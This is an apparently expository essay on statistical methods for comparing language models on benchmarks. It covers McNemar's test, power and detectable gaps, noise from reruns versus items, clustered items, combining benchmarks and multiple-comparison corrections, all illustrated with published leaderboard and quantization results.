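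Similar models disagree on fewer items, so a given gap between them is easier to detect. In the MMLU-Pro results that Kotawala reanalyzed, the models in seventh and eighth place are 0.91 points apart, with b = 352 and c = 242. Those in eighth and ninth place are 0.86 points apart, with b = 787 and c = 684. The gaps are nearly the same, but the discordance rate is 4.9% for the first pair and 12.2% for the second. Detecting a gap of the observed size takes 4,628 items for the first pair. For the second, it takes 13,086, which is more than MMLU-Pro has.

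Kübler and colleagues point out that the effect of having more discordant items, the only items the test uses, depends on what stays fixed. If the accuracy gap stays fixed, additional discordant items have to split evenly between the models, so they add only noise and make the gap harder to detect. If one model instead wins a fixed share of the discordant items, say 55%, more of them provide more evidence, as more tosses do for a biased coin, but the accuracy gap also grows.

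Both effects appear in the power calculation for *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 45 paired scenarios about what AI agents are authorized to do. If 10 scenarios are discordant, one side has to win about 92% of them, and the smallest detectable difference is about 18.5 points. If all 45 are discordant, one side has to win only about 71% of them, but the smallest detectable difference rises to 42.4 points.

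As Kübler and colleagues note, there is therefore no general answer to how many items it takes to detect a drop of 0.2 points. For 95% power with a one-sided test, the formula gives about 113,000 items if 4.2% are discordant and about 244,000 if 9% are, and both rates occur in their experiments.

Researchers often use far fewer items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) examines methods that choose which frames of a long video a model sees. Papers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points, sometimes from only a few hundred questions. With 200 questions, Lin calculated a minimum detectable effect of 8.3 to 10.4 points. Lin then tested several methods on all 900 questions about long videos in the benchmark Video-MME. One method, which combined frame selection with a transcript of the soundtrack, had gained 6.5 points on the 200 questions used during development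 but gained only 1.7 on the full set. When Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full results, this method's effect had the opposite sign in 35.8% of them.

Small benchmarks also exaggerate the gains that reach significance. With 200 items and a discordance rate of 20%, an observed gap has to exceed 6.2 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, it can reach significance only when the observed gap is more than three times as large.

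Benchmarks for AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line interface, has fewer than 100. Wang argues that even if the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing, the ordinary statistical standards apply once several models solve some of them, and not all the same ones. Nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved a famous open problem, but every model would usually score zero on a benchmark made of such problems. With 100 tasks and a discordance rate of 20%, the smallest detectable gap is about 12 points.

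### Scores near the ceiling

An item can be discordant only if one of the two models gets it wrong, so the discordance rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. Two models that each score 98% disagree on at most 4% of the items. A typical figure follows from Wang's finding that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, p(1 − p), which falls toward zero as the accuracy p approaches 100%. On a benchmark of 1,000 items this gives:

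| Accuracy | Discordant items | Smallest detectable gap | As a share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 4.4 points | 9% |
| 80% | 160 | 3.5 points | 18% |
| 95% | 48 | 1.9 points | 39% |
| 98% | 20 | 1.2 points | 62% |

As accuracy approaches 100%, the benchmark can detect a gap of fewer percentage points, but the room for improvement shrinks faster than the detectable gap. A new model has to remove about a tenth of the old model's errors for the test to reliably detect the improvement when the old model scores 50%, and more than half when it scores 98%.

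When a model's score is nearly perfect, no improvement on it can be significant. Suppose a model solves 161 of HumanEval's 164 problems. A model that solves all 164 would produce three discordant items, all in its favor, and the exact test gives p = 0.25 for a split of 3 to 0. The test needs at least six discordant items to reach significance, so no model can be significantly better than one that makes five errors or fewer, however large the benchmark is. The same problem arises when two models fail almost every item, because they can disagree on only a few.

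### Forty pairs on one leaderboard and nine on another

Kotawala used the formula to check how many of the gaps on two public leaderboards of open-weight models are large enough for their benchmarks to detect. From the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kotawala took the item-level results of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The five models form ten pairs, which gives 40 comparisons across four benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K). From the second version, Kotawala took the ten best models on MMLU-Pro and compared each with the next one down, which adds nine comparisons.

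For every pair, Kotawala calculated the number of items needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A pair counts as unresolved if the benchmark has fewer items than that. On the first leaderboard, 11 of the 40 pairs were unresolved:

| Observed gap | Pairs | Unresolved | Median of items needed ÷ items available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
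| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The most extreme case was a pair of models on Winogrande with b = 121 and c = 120, for which the formula gives a required size of 2.4 million items. Kotawala advises reading this as "far beyond resolution" rather than as a precise item count.

On MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 adjacent pairs were unresolved, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.86 points. Every gap of 0.91 points or more was resolved, whereas on the first leaderboard no gap below 2 points was. MMLU-Pro is about ten times the size of ARC-Challenge or Winogrande, and several of its top models are closely related. So neither 5 points nor any other figure from the table works as a general rule for when a gap is large enough.

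The counts are fairly stable, ranging from 9 to 12 of the 40 pairs and from 2 to 4 of the 9 when the estimated correlations are moved up or down by 0.10. These counts assume that all questions are independent and that each pair is the only one tested. Some of them rise when Kotawala allows for related questions or for the number of tests.

Kotawala also ran a small check on four newer models, using 3,000 items sampled from MMLU-Pro. Removing every item on which any model's run had failed with an error left 1,350. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 differed by 2.8 points on these items, and the pair was unresolved. Losing that many items to failed runs raises the smallest detectable gap by about half.

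### The resolution ratio and the problem with observed gaps

Kotawala summarizes each comparison with a resolution ratio, the number of items in the benchmark divided by the number needed. A pair is resolved if the ratio is at least 1. In the three-model example, the ratios are 0.24 for A against B, 0.43 for B against C and 1.20 for A against C.

For a single pair, the ratio adds no information to the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. If z is the observed gap divided by its standard error, the ratio is z²/7.85, so a ratio of 1 corresponds to z = 2.80, or a p-value of about 0.005. A pair therefore counts as resolved only if it meets a threshold about ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. The eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro differ significantly (p = 0.008) but count as unresolved, with a ratio of 0.92. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, whose p-value of 0.049 depended on the version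 of the test, have a ratio of about one half. The number of unresolved pairs can thus exceed the number of statistical ties. On MMLU-Pro, four pairs are unresolved, but the ordinary test fails to separate only three of them.

The ratio is easier to interpret than the p-value, which is of little use to someone planning a benchmark. For A against B, the p-value is 0.17, and the ratio of 0.24 means that the benchmark would need about four times as many items to detect a gap of this size reliably.

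A well-known objection applies to calculations like this one, and Kotawala credits it to a 2001 article by Hoenig and Heisey. Researchers who find no significant difference sometimes calculate the test's power as if the observed effect were the true one, then use the result to interpret their finding. This "observed power" is determined by the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. Observed power is therefore low for every non-significant result, even when the models are equal, so it isn't separate evidence that the benchmark was too small.

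Kotawala replies that the ratio is meant to show how large a benchmark would have to be to detect a gap of the displayed size, whatever the test found. It does not show whether a ranking is true, and it does not overturn the p-value.

It would be wrong to treat that number as precise, however.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap between A and B runs from −0.7 to 3.7 points. About 700 items are enough to detect a true gap near the upper end, but no number of items is enough if the true gap is zero. Kotawala found the same uncertainty in real data when resampling the items of the seven closest pairs on the first leaderboard. Only four pairs remained clearly unresolved. A benchmark's designers can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand what size of gap is worth detecting. At a discordance rate of 12%, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 9,400 items.

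### Detecting small losses in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues ran their original and compressed models on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. For Llama-3.3 70B they left out the mathematics benchmark, where a formatting problem had pushed the original model's score close to zero, and 20,282 items remained. The table gives a selection of their results, with a one-sided test on all items together. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

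| Model | Change | Discordant items | Drop in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | None (second run) | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Different hardware | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8-bit floating-point numbers | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8-bit integers | 7.5% | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8-bit working memory | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | Below 0.00001 |
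| Llama-3.3 70B | 8-bit integers | 4.2% | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 8-bit working memory | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

Even when an unchanged model was run a second time, 331 items flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The researchers had turned off random sampling, but computers round intermediate results, and the order of the additions can change the rounding. Accuracy hardly changed, because 163 items flipped in one direction and 168 in the other. Of the 331 flips, 328 were in the mathematics benchmark.

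The share of flipped items is a poor guide to whether a model has become worse. In two 8-bit versions of the 8B model, 7.5% and 8.7% of the items flipped with no detectable loss of accuracy, while in the version with 8-bit working memory, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.79 points. Kübler and colleagues compare their test with two rules of thumb from earlier work, which flag a model if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points or if at least 5% of the items flip. The first rule misses the 0.79-point loss. The second wrongly flags the two versions with no detectable loss and misses the 70B model with 8-bit integers, which lost 0.61 points although only 4.2% of the items flipped.

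That last result also shows that 8-bit compression is not always harmless. For another 8-bit version of the 8B model, the test on all items detected no loss, but two other ways of combining the six benchmarks did detect one.

According to the paper's abstract, the method can confidently attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation. This claim rests on the last row of the table and seems a little optimistic given the formula. With 20,282 items, a discordance rate of 4.2% and a one-sided test, the smallest drop detectable with 80% power is about 0.36 points. The test would miss a true drop of 0.29 points in more than a third of samples. For the 8B model, whose answers flip on more items, the smallest detectable drop is nearly half a point even with 25,282 items. Its 8-bit floating-point version may still have a small loss, since the 95% confidence interval extends from a gain of 0.41 points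 to a drop of 0.33.

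## Repeated answers, related questions and several benchmarks

The calculations so far assume that each model gives one right-or-wrong result per item and that the items are independent. Real evaluations often violate these assumptions, because a language model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next, and many benchmarks contain groups of related items. Papers also tend to report several benchmarks, and readers want a single verdict from them.

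### Noise from the model and noise from the items

Language models build an answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A model therefore has some probability, from 0 to 1, of answering any given question correctly.

Wang uses this to split the variance of a model's score into two parts. Prediction noise is the variation between runs on the same item. Data noise is the variation between items, which matters because the benchmark could have contained other items. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gets item i right, and p is the average over all items, then

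p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The left side is the total variance, and the terms on the right are the data variance and the prediction variance. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 80%, and so a total variance of 0.16. One always solves the same 80% of the items, so all of its variance is data variance, and a rerun reproduces its score exactly. The other has an 80% chance of solving each item, so all of its variance is prediction variance, but we can't distinguish it from the first model with a single run.

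The same split applies to the gap between two models. Their prediction variances add because one model's random choices on an item don't affect the other's. The data variance of the gap is the variance across items of the difference between their success probabilities. When the same items are hard for both models, their probabilities are similar on each item, so this variance can be small even if difficulty varies a lot. Pairing therefore removes much of the data variance but none of the prediction variance.

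A simple theory helps explain Wang's rule of thumb that the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p). Suppose a model's success probabilities pᵢ follow the U-shaped Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, with many items that the model almost always or almost never solves and fewer in between. Its prediction variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), is then exactly half of p(1 − p). If both models have the same probability on each item, the gap between them has no data variance, and their two prediction variances add up to p(1 − p).

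The rule fits better than this theory would suggest. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. The rule fails for models that are close to random guessing on multiple-choice questions, where the noise is nearer to that of two independent models. In the three-model example, it overestimates the variance for A against B a little, giving 0.16 when the actual value is 0.12.

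At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise left after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Researchers can reduce prediction noise by running each model many times and averaging, so this finding means that they can often detect much smaller gaps without any new items. For two models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, the figures are:

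| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging each help a little on their own but a lot together, because they reduce different sources of noise: pairing deals with the differences in difficulty between items, and averaging with the randomness of the answers.

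The benefit is largest for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, testing both on SWE-bench Verified throughout training. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. With one answer per item, the difference between the runs was not significant (z = 1.7). Averaging each item's score over five successive saved versions of each model raised z to 3.5.

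Not every pair of models follows this pattern. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran two versions of Llama and two of Qwen ten times each on 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, at a temperature of 0.7. Reruns accounted for about 11% of the variance in the older Qwen model's results and 4% in the newer one's. A rough calculation from these figures gives a paired prediction variance of 0.04. But on the 652 items where a change was measurable, the two versions' success rates differed by an average of 67 percentage points, which implies a paired data variance of at least 0.14. Even unlimited reruns would lower the standard error for these two models by only about a tenth. Ten runs on a few hundred items are enough to find out which kind of noise dominates, and this check seems worth doing before running more.

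Cacioli's results for Llama also show that a single run reveals little about an individual item. In single runs with random sampling turned off, 329 items changed between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Ten runs per version showed no reliable change on 83 of these. They showed a reliable change on 425 items, 179 of which the single runs missed. (Thus 25% of the flagged items were unchanged. The abstract instead says that single runs wrongly flag 25% of unchanged items, but the correct figure is about 5%.) McNemar's test can still be sound on the totals from such runs, but a list of the discordant items is a poor guide to which problems one model can solve and the other can't.

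### Several runs of the same items

Suppose that three quarters of the variance of the gap between A and B is prediction noise, and that each model answers all 1,000 items five times. It is tempting to enter all 5,000 pairs of answers into one McNemar table. This is wrong, because the benchmark still has only 1,000 items. With K runs of N items, the variance of the accuracy gap is

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N.

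More runs shrink only the second term. Counting K × N separate items divides the data variance by K as well. For A and B, the results are:

| Analysis | Standard error | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.10 points | 2.2 points |
| Five runs, averaged for each item | 0.70 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited runs, averaged for each item | 0.55 points | 1.1 points |
| Five runs, wrongly counted as 5,000 items | 0.49 points | 1.0 points |

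Counting each run as a separate question gives a smaller standard error than a correct analysis would give even with unlimited runs. The error is worst when each model repeats its own answers in every run. With five runs, the split of 68 to 53 then becomes 340 to 265, and the p-value falls from 0.17 to 0.002, although the reruns have added no information.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately demonstrates it in a comparison of two settings of a training method. The comparison uses 90 pairs of results, but many come from the same data set, and some are two readings of the same trained model. Treating the pairs as independent overstates the amount of data roughly tenfold. The difference between the settings is significant when the analysis counts all 90 pairs separately, but not when it groups them properly.

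The valid method is to average each model's runs on each item and then compare the averages. If A solves an item in four runs out of five and B solves it in two, the difference for that item is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With 1,000 items, there are 1,000 differences. Their mean is the accuracy gap, and their standard deviation divided by √1,000 is its standard error. This is valid for any number of runs, because each item contributes one observation and the spread of the differences includes the prediction noise that remains after averaging. McNemar's test no longer applies because the scores are fractions, but the z test and the permutation test from the section on calculating the p-value still do.

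Separating prediction noise from data noise takes more care. An average of five runs still contains a fifth of the prediction variance, so the spread of the averages overstates the data noise. On MATH500, Wang found that ignoring this made estimates of the paired data variance wrong by about 70%, however many items there were. For prediction noise, calculating the variance within each item and averaging over the items gives a far more stable estimate than taking the standard deviation of the total scores from the same few runs.

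The spread of total scores also leaves out data noise entirely, which is a more basic problem with using it as an error bar. Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for confidence intervals of this kind. If a model always gave the same answers, such an interval would have zero width on a benchmark of any size.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to repeat their experiments and to justify the number of repetitions, either with a power analysis or by checking that the results have settled. The variance formula shows that, for a fixed number of answers, new items reduce the error at least as much as reruns, because they shrink both terms of the formula. Reruns are useful when no new items are left, which is the case on most benchmarks after one pass.

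A researcher can also use only one run per model. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on magnetic resonance imaging, bases its McNemar tests on one designated run per model and keeps all reruns separate. This is valid as long as nobody picks the run for its score, but it loses the extra precision that reruns can provide.

### What a majority vote changes

Some papers turn several runs into one right-or-wrong result by majority vote. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) ran each model three times on every case and counted a case as correct if at least two answers were correct. McNemar's test then works as usual, since each model has one result per item.

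With voting, however, the test compares two voting systems rather than two models that answer once. If a model has probability p of solving an item, it wins a vote of three with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a 90% chance rises to 97% and a 40% chance falls to 35%. Wang gives the example of one model with a 60% chance on every item and another with a 90% chance. With enough votes, the 30-point gap disappears because both score 100%.

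Which of these results is right depends on how people will use the models. Average accuracy is the relevant measure if users will ask each question once, but if a product will take a vote among repeated answers, the test should do the same. The ranking can even reverse when a reliable checker is available, as with formal proofs. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving each item, and another always solves half of the items and never the rest. The second has the higher average (50% against 10%), but with many attempts and a checker, the first solves every item and the second still solves only half.

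### Items that belong together

A benchmark may ask ten questions about one passage or generate fifty problems from one template by changing the numbers. A model that misreads the passage may get several of the questions wrong. The items in such a group, or cluster, are not independent, so McNemar's test overstates the evidence.

The design effect measures by how much. For clusters of m items, the variance of the accuracy gap is larger than for independent items by a factor of

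1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar the results are within a cluster. It is 0 if the items are independent and 1 if all the items in a cluster give the same result. Here, the result for each item is the difference between the two models. A passage that is equally hard for both models does not raise the ICC, because its difficulty cancels out. The ICC is high only if some passages favor one model and some favor the other.

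Suppose the 1,000 items in the three-model example come from 100 passages with ten questions each. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, and the p-value for A against C rises from 0.002 to 0.011. With an ICC of 0.20, the design effect is 2.8, the benchmark is equivalent to about 360 independent items, and the p-value is 0.066.

Medical statisticians have adapted McNemar's test to this situation, because one patient often contributes several measurements. McCarthy (2007), in *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data*, sets out two versions, by Obuchowski (1998) and by Durkalski and colleagues (2003). Both start by calculating bₖ − cₖ for each cluster k, the number of items that only the first model gets right minus the number that only the second gets right. Obuchowski's statistic simplifies to

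(K − 1)/K × (sum of (bₖ − cₖ))² / (sum of (bₖ − cₖ)²),

where K is now the number of clusters. Durkalski's has the same form without the first factor, but divides each bₖ − cₖ by the number of items in the cluster. Analysts compare either statistic with the same chi-square distribution as before. If every cluster contains a single item, the sum of squares is just b + c, and Durkalski's version becomes the ordinary McNemar statistic.

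McCarthy's example compares two kinds of scan, PET and SPECT, on 51 healthy glands in 21 patients. PET alone was right on one gland and SPECT alone on seven, so the ordinary McNemar statistic is 6²/8 = 4.5, with p = 0.034. But four of the seven glands belong to just two patients. Obuchowski's version of the test gives p = 0.090 and Durkalski's gives p = 0.128, so the difference is no longer significant.

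Obuchowski's version of the test weights every item equally, so it matches an ordinary accuracy score, while Durkalski's weights every cluster equally, so it matches a score that averages over passages or subjects. Both need a reasonable number of clusters, however many items there are.

Medical AI studies currently use both versions. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* applies Obuchowski's, with a cluster for each pair of human readers. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules on the Ultrasound Console* applies Durkalski's because one patient can have several nodules. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* also uses Durkalski's, for a questionnaire in which the same two people answer several questions on each topic, which is similar to a benchmark with several questions per passage.

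### Clusters on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala applied the design effect to the nine pairs of neighboring models among the ten best on MMLU-Pro, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters averaging 859 items each. The number of unresolved pairs, whose gaps are too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, rose from four to six.

For most pairs, the ICC was tiny, with a median of 0.001. But in clusters this large, even a small ICC has a big effect:

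| Pair | Gap | ICC | Design effect | Items needed if independent | Items needed with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th | 6.61 points | 0.036 | 31.5 | 432 | 13,621 |
| 5th and 6th | 1.88 points | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 5,786 | 39,009 |

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 items, so both of these pairs change from resolved to unresolved. The gap between fourth and fifth place is almost seven points and would normally be beyond doubt, but it comes largely from certain subjects and might have been quite different with others.

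Fourteen clusters are few, so Kotawala checked how stable the count is. When the 14 subjects were resampled 1,000 times, five or six pairs were unresolved in all but one of the resamples. Leaving out each subject in turn also gave five or six. The definition of a cluster made more difference:

| Clusters | Unresolved pairs out of 9 |
|---|---|
| None, or 14 random groups | 4 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 |
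| 14 subjects | 6 |
| 4 levels of difficulty | 9 |

The 28 half-subjects are hard to justify, because items in different halves of physics are surely as related as items in the same half. Splitting a cluster this way simply halves m and with it most of the design effect. The difficulty levels are also doubtful. There are only four, and Kotawala based them on how well the same ten models did on each item, so the clusters partly depend on the results they are supposed to correct.

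Even treating subjects as clusters is debatable, because the design effect assumes that the clusters are a random sample from a larger population. That assumption suits passages, since another version of the benchmark would use other passages. But another version of MMLU-Pro would probably cover the same 14 subjects. If the subjects are fixed, the differences between them are not due to chance, and the adjustment makes the test too conservative. The adjustment is appropriate only if the claim extends to other subjects. Kotawala calls the analysis a sensitivity check and does not present six as the correct count. For a typical benchmark, the sensible default is to adjust for shared passages and templates, and to report results by subject when the gap varies a lot between subjects.

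### One verdict from several benchmarks

An analyst can combine two models' results on several benchmarks in more than one way. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests of whether a compressed model is worse than the original, all based on the one-sided exact McNemar test.

The pooled test adds up b and c over all the benchmarks and runs a single McNemar test on the totals. This treats the items as one benchmark, so large benchmarks dominate the result.

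The largest-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and keeps the highest value. The highest of several values is often large by chance, so the ordinary normal distribution doesn't apply. A computer repeatedly simulates equal models by tossing a fair coin for every discordant item, and records the highest value each time. The p-value is the share of simulations with a value at least as high as the observed one.

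Fisher's method combines the p-values from several benchmarks by adding their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2. If the T benchmarks are independent and the models are equally accurate, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Several moderately small p-values can together provide strong evidence that the models differ.

Kübler and colleagues compared the tests in simulations with up to 20 benchmarks of 500 to 10,000 items, with 10% of the items discordant. All three tests kept the false positive rate at about 5% or below. When the compressed model was slightly worse on every benchmark, getting 52% of the discordant items wrong, the pooled test detected the drop most often. When the model was clearly worse on one benchmark (58% wrong) and unchanged on the rest, the largest-drop test detected it most often, and the pooled test lost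 power with each unchanged benchmark added. Fisher's method ranked between the other two in power in both cases.

A version of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights shows how far apart the tests can be on real data:

| Benchmark | Items | Only original right | Only compressed right | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | 79 | 83 | 0.65 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 17 | 4 | 0.004 |
| IFEval | 541 | 30 | 26 | 0.34 |
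| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 | 0.93 |
| MuSR | 756 | 10 | 3 | 0.05 |

The pooled test detects no change in accuracy over all 25,282 items (577 to 549, p = 0.21), because the compressed model's gains on MMLU-Pro offset its losses elsewhere. The largest-drop test picks out GPQA and gives p = 0.014, and Fisher's method gives p = 0.013. Both results indicate that the model probably got worse on at least one benchmark, which is consistent with the pooled result.

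For a final decision, Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This catches more kinds of damage, but the false positive rate could in theory reach 15%, though it was lower in simulations. A cautious reader can multiply the smallest p-value by three before comparing it with 5%. The 8-bit version above would still count as worse, with an adjusted p-value of 0.040. The 0.29-point drop in Llama-3.3 70B would not, because its pooled p-value would rise from 0.025 to 0.075. If the analyst had chosen the pooled test in advance, no adjustment would be needed and the drop would count.

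The largest-drop test and Fisher's method also depend on what counts as one benchmark. Splitting MMLU-Pro into its 14 subjects would change both p-values but not the result of the pooled test. Anyone who uses either of the first two therefore has to choose the list of benchmarks before seeing the scores.

For two unrelated models, where either could be better, Fisher's method needs some care. With two-sided p-values, a win for A on one benchmark and a win for B on another both count as evidence of a difference, so a significant result doesn't show which model is better overall. Wang recommends combining z-scores instead, since they keep their sign. Each benchmark's z gets a weight w, and the combined value is

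z = (sum of w × z) / √(sum of w²).

The combined z-score depends heavily on the weights. For the six benchmarks in the table, equal weights give z = 2.02, and weights of √N, which count every item about equally, give z = 0.50. Wang suggests starting with equal weights, because different benchmarks may test different abilities. That seems reasonable if each benchmark was chosen to represent a separate skill, but less so if one is just much smaller than the rest. Either way, the separate z-scores belong next to the combined one.

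### These items or items like them

How to handle reruns, clusters and weights depends on what the accuracy figure is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected accuracy on the fixed set of items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on all items of a similar kind.

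For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the only noise is prediction noise, which enough reruns can reduce to almost nothing. For generalized accuracy, there is also data noise, which only more items can reduce. Suppose A and B from the earlier example have five runs each, and three quarters of the variance is due to prediction noise. The gap between them is then significant if it exceeds about 0.8 points for benchmark accuracy, or 1.4 points for generalized accuracy. If the observed gap were 1 point, A would be significantly better on these 1,000 items but not on similar items in general.

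Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that confidence intervals on GPQA-Diamond are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and notes that some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error formula, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √N, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

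The average score alone doesn't determine the error, as two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show. A set of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the penguin task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. Adding new questions would therefore reduce the error more on that task, while rerunning the models on the same questions would help more on the fallacies task.

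Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model for estimating generalized accuracy. It calculates the probability of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the item's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. On their data, this gave similar accuracies with narrower confidence intervals. The intervals are narrower because the mixed model makes additional assumptions, which the data can only partly confirm.

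Other researchers use such models instead of McNemar's test or alongside it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five ways of prompting language models to grade answers, using the same 400 items for each, and found that the mixed model and McNemar's test agreed closely. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) asked several models the same yes-or-no questions about each of 200 research papers, and its statistical model included a term for each paper to account for the clustering. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has developed a Bayesian version called HiBayES for evaluations with a nested structure, including those with fewer than 20 data points.

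A mixed model accounts for repeated runs properly only if it includes the right terms. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran the same prompts several times under different conditions, such as with and without web search, and included one term per prompt. That term captures how hard a prompt is under all conditions, but not how much the prompt favors one condition over another. This second kind of variation is the noise in a paired comparison. For a claim about other prompts, the model needs a further term for it, because otherwise the model treats the reruns much as if they were new prompts. For a claim about the tested prompts alone, the simpler model can be enough.

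Benchmark accuracy is the right target when you care about those particular questions. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions are all published, and a list of important open problems. But most people who consult a leaderboard want to know how a model will do on questions outside the benchmark.

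## Testing many pairs of models

Most leaderboards list far more than two models. Testing every pair among K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests, which is 3 for three models, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Each additional test is another chance to report a difference that doesn't exist.

### How false findings add up

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding of a difference in a stated set of tests, called a family. If all the models are equally accurate and m independent tests each have a 5% false positive rate, the family-wise rate is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. But tests of model pairs are not independent, because pairs share models. If a sample of items happens to suit model A, A looks too good in every pair that includes it. False findings therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is somewhat lower than the formula gives. The table gives this chance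 for equally accurate models on a large benchmark, assuming the same discordance rate for every pair.

| Models | Pairs | At least one false finding | The same if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 14% |
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 26% |
| 10 | 45 | 63% | 90% |
| 20 | 190 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equal models answering the same 400 questions. Without correction, at least one pairwise test was significant in 19.2% of the runs, which agrees with the table.

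A less strict alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported differences that are false. If 40 of the 45 pairs come out as different, a false discovery rate of 5% allows about two of the 40 to be wrong, while a family-wise error rate of 5% means there is usually no mistake among them.

The family-wise error rate suits tables from which readers will cite individual claims, such as "A is better than C" or "this model is in first place". When someone is screening for promising differences to follow up and can accept a few false positives, the false discovery rate is a better fit. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* uses both. Its ten main tests compare a reference model with five other models on two measures, with a family-wise correction across all ten. For exploratory results, such as the detection rate for each disease,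 it controls only the false discovery rate.

On a long leaderboard, most pairs of models are easy to tell apart, so limiting the false discovery rate can still allow many false differences between models with similar scores. Suppose 395 models form 77,815 pairs, of which 90% differ clearly and the rest are truly equal. The standard method for limiting the false discovery rate to 5% would then test each equal pair at a significance level of about 4.5% and report about 350 false differences. These would be only half a percent of all reported differences, but they would all be between models with similar scores, which are the pairs readers care about most.

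### Which pairs belong to the family

The correction depends on the size of the family, so the analyst has to choose the family before seeing the results. With ten models, the usual choices are:

| Family | Tests | Do the scores determine which pairs to test? |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 45 | No |
| Each model against a baseline named in advance | 9 | No |
| Neighbors in the ranking | 9 | Yes |
| Each model against the top scorer | 9 | Yes |

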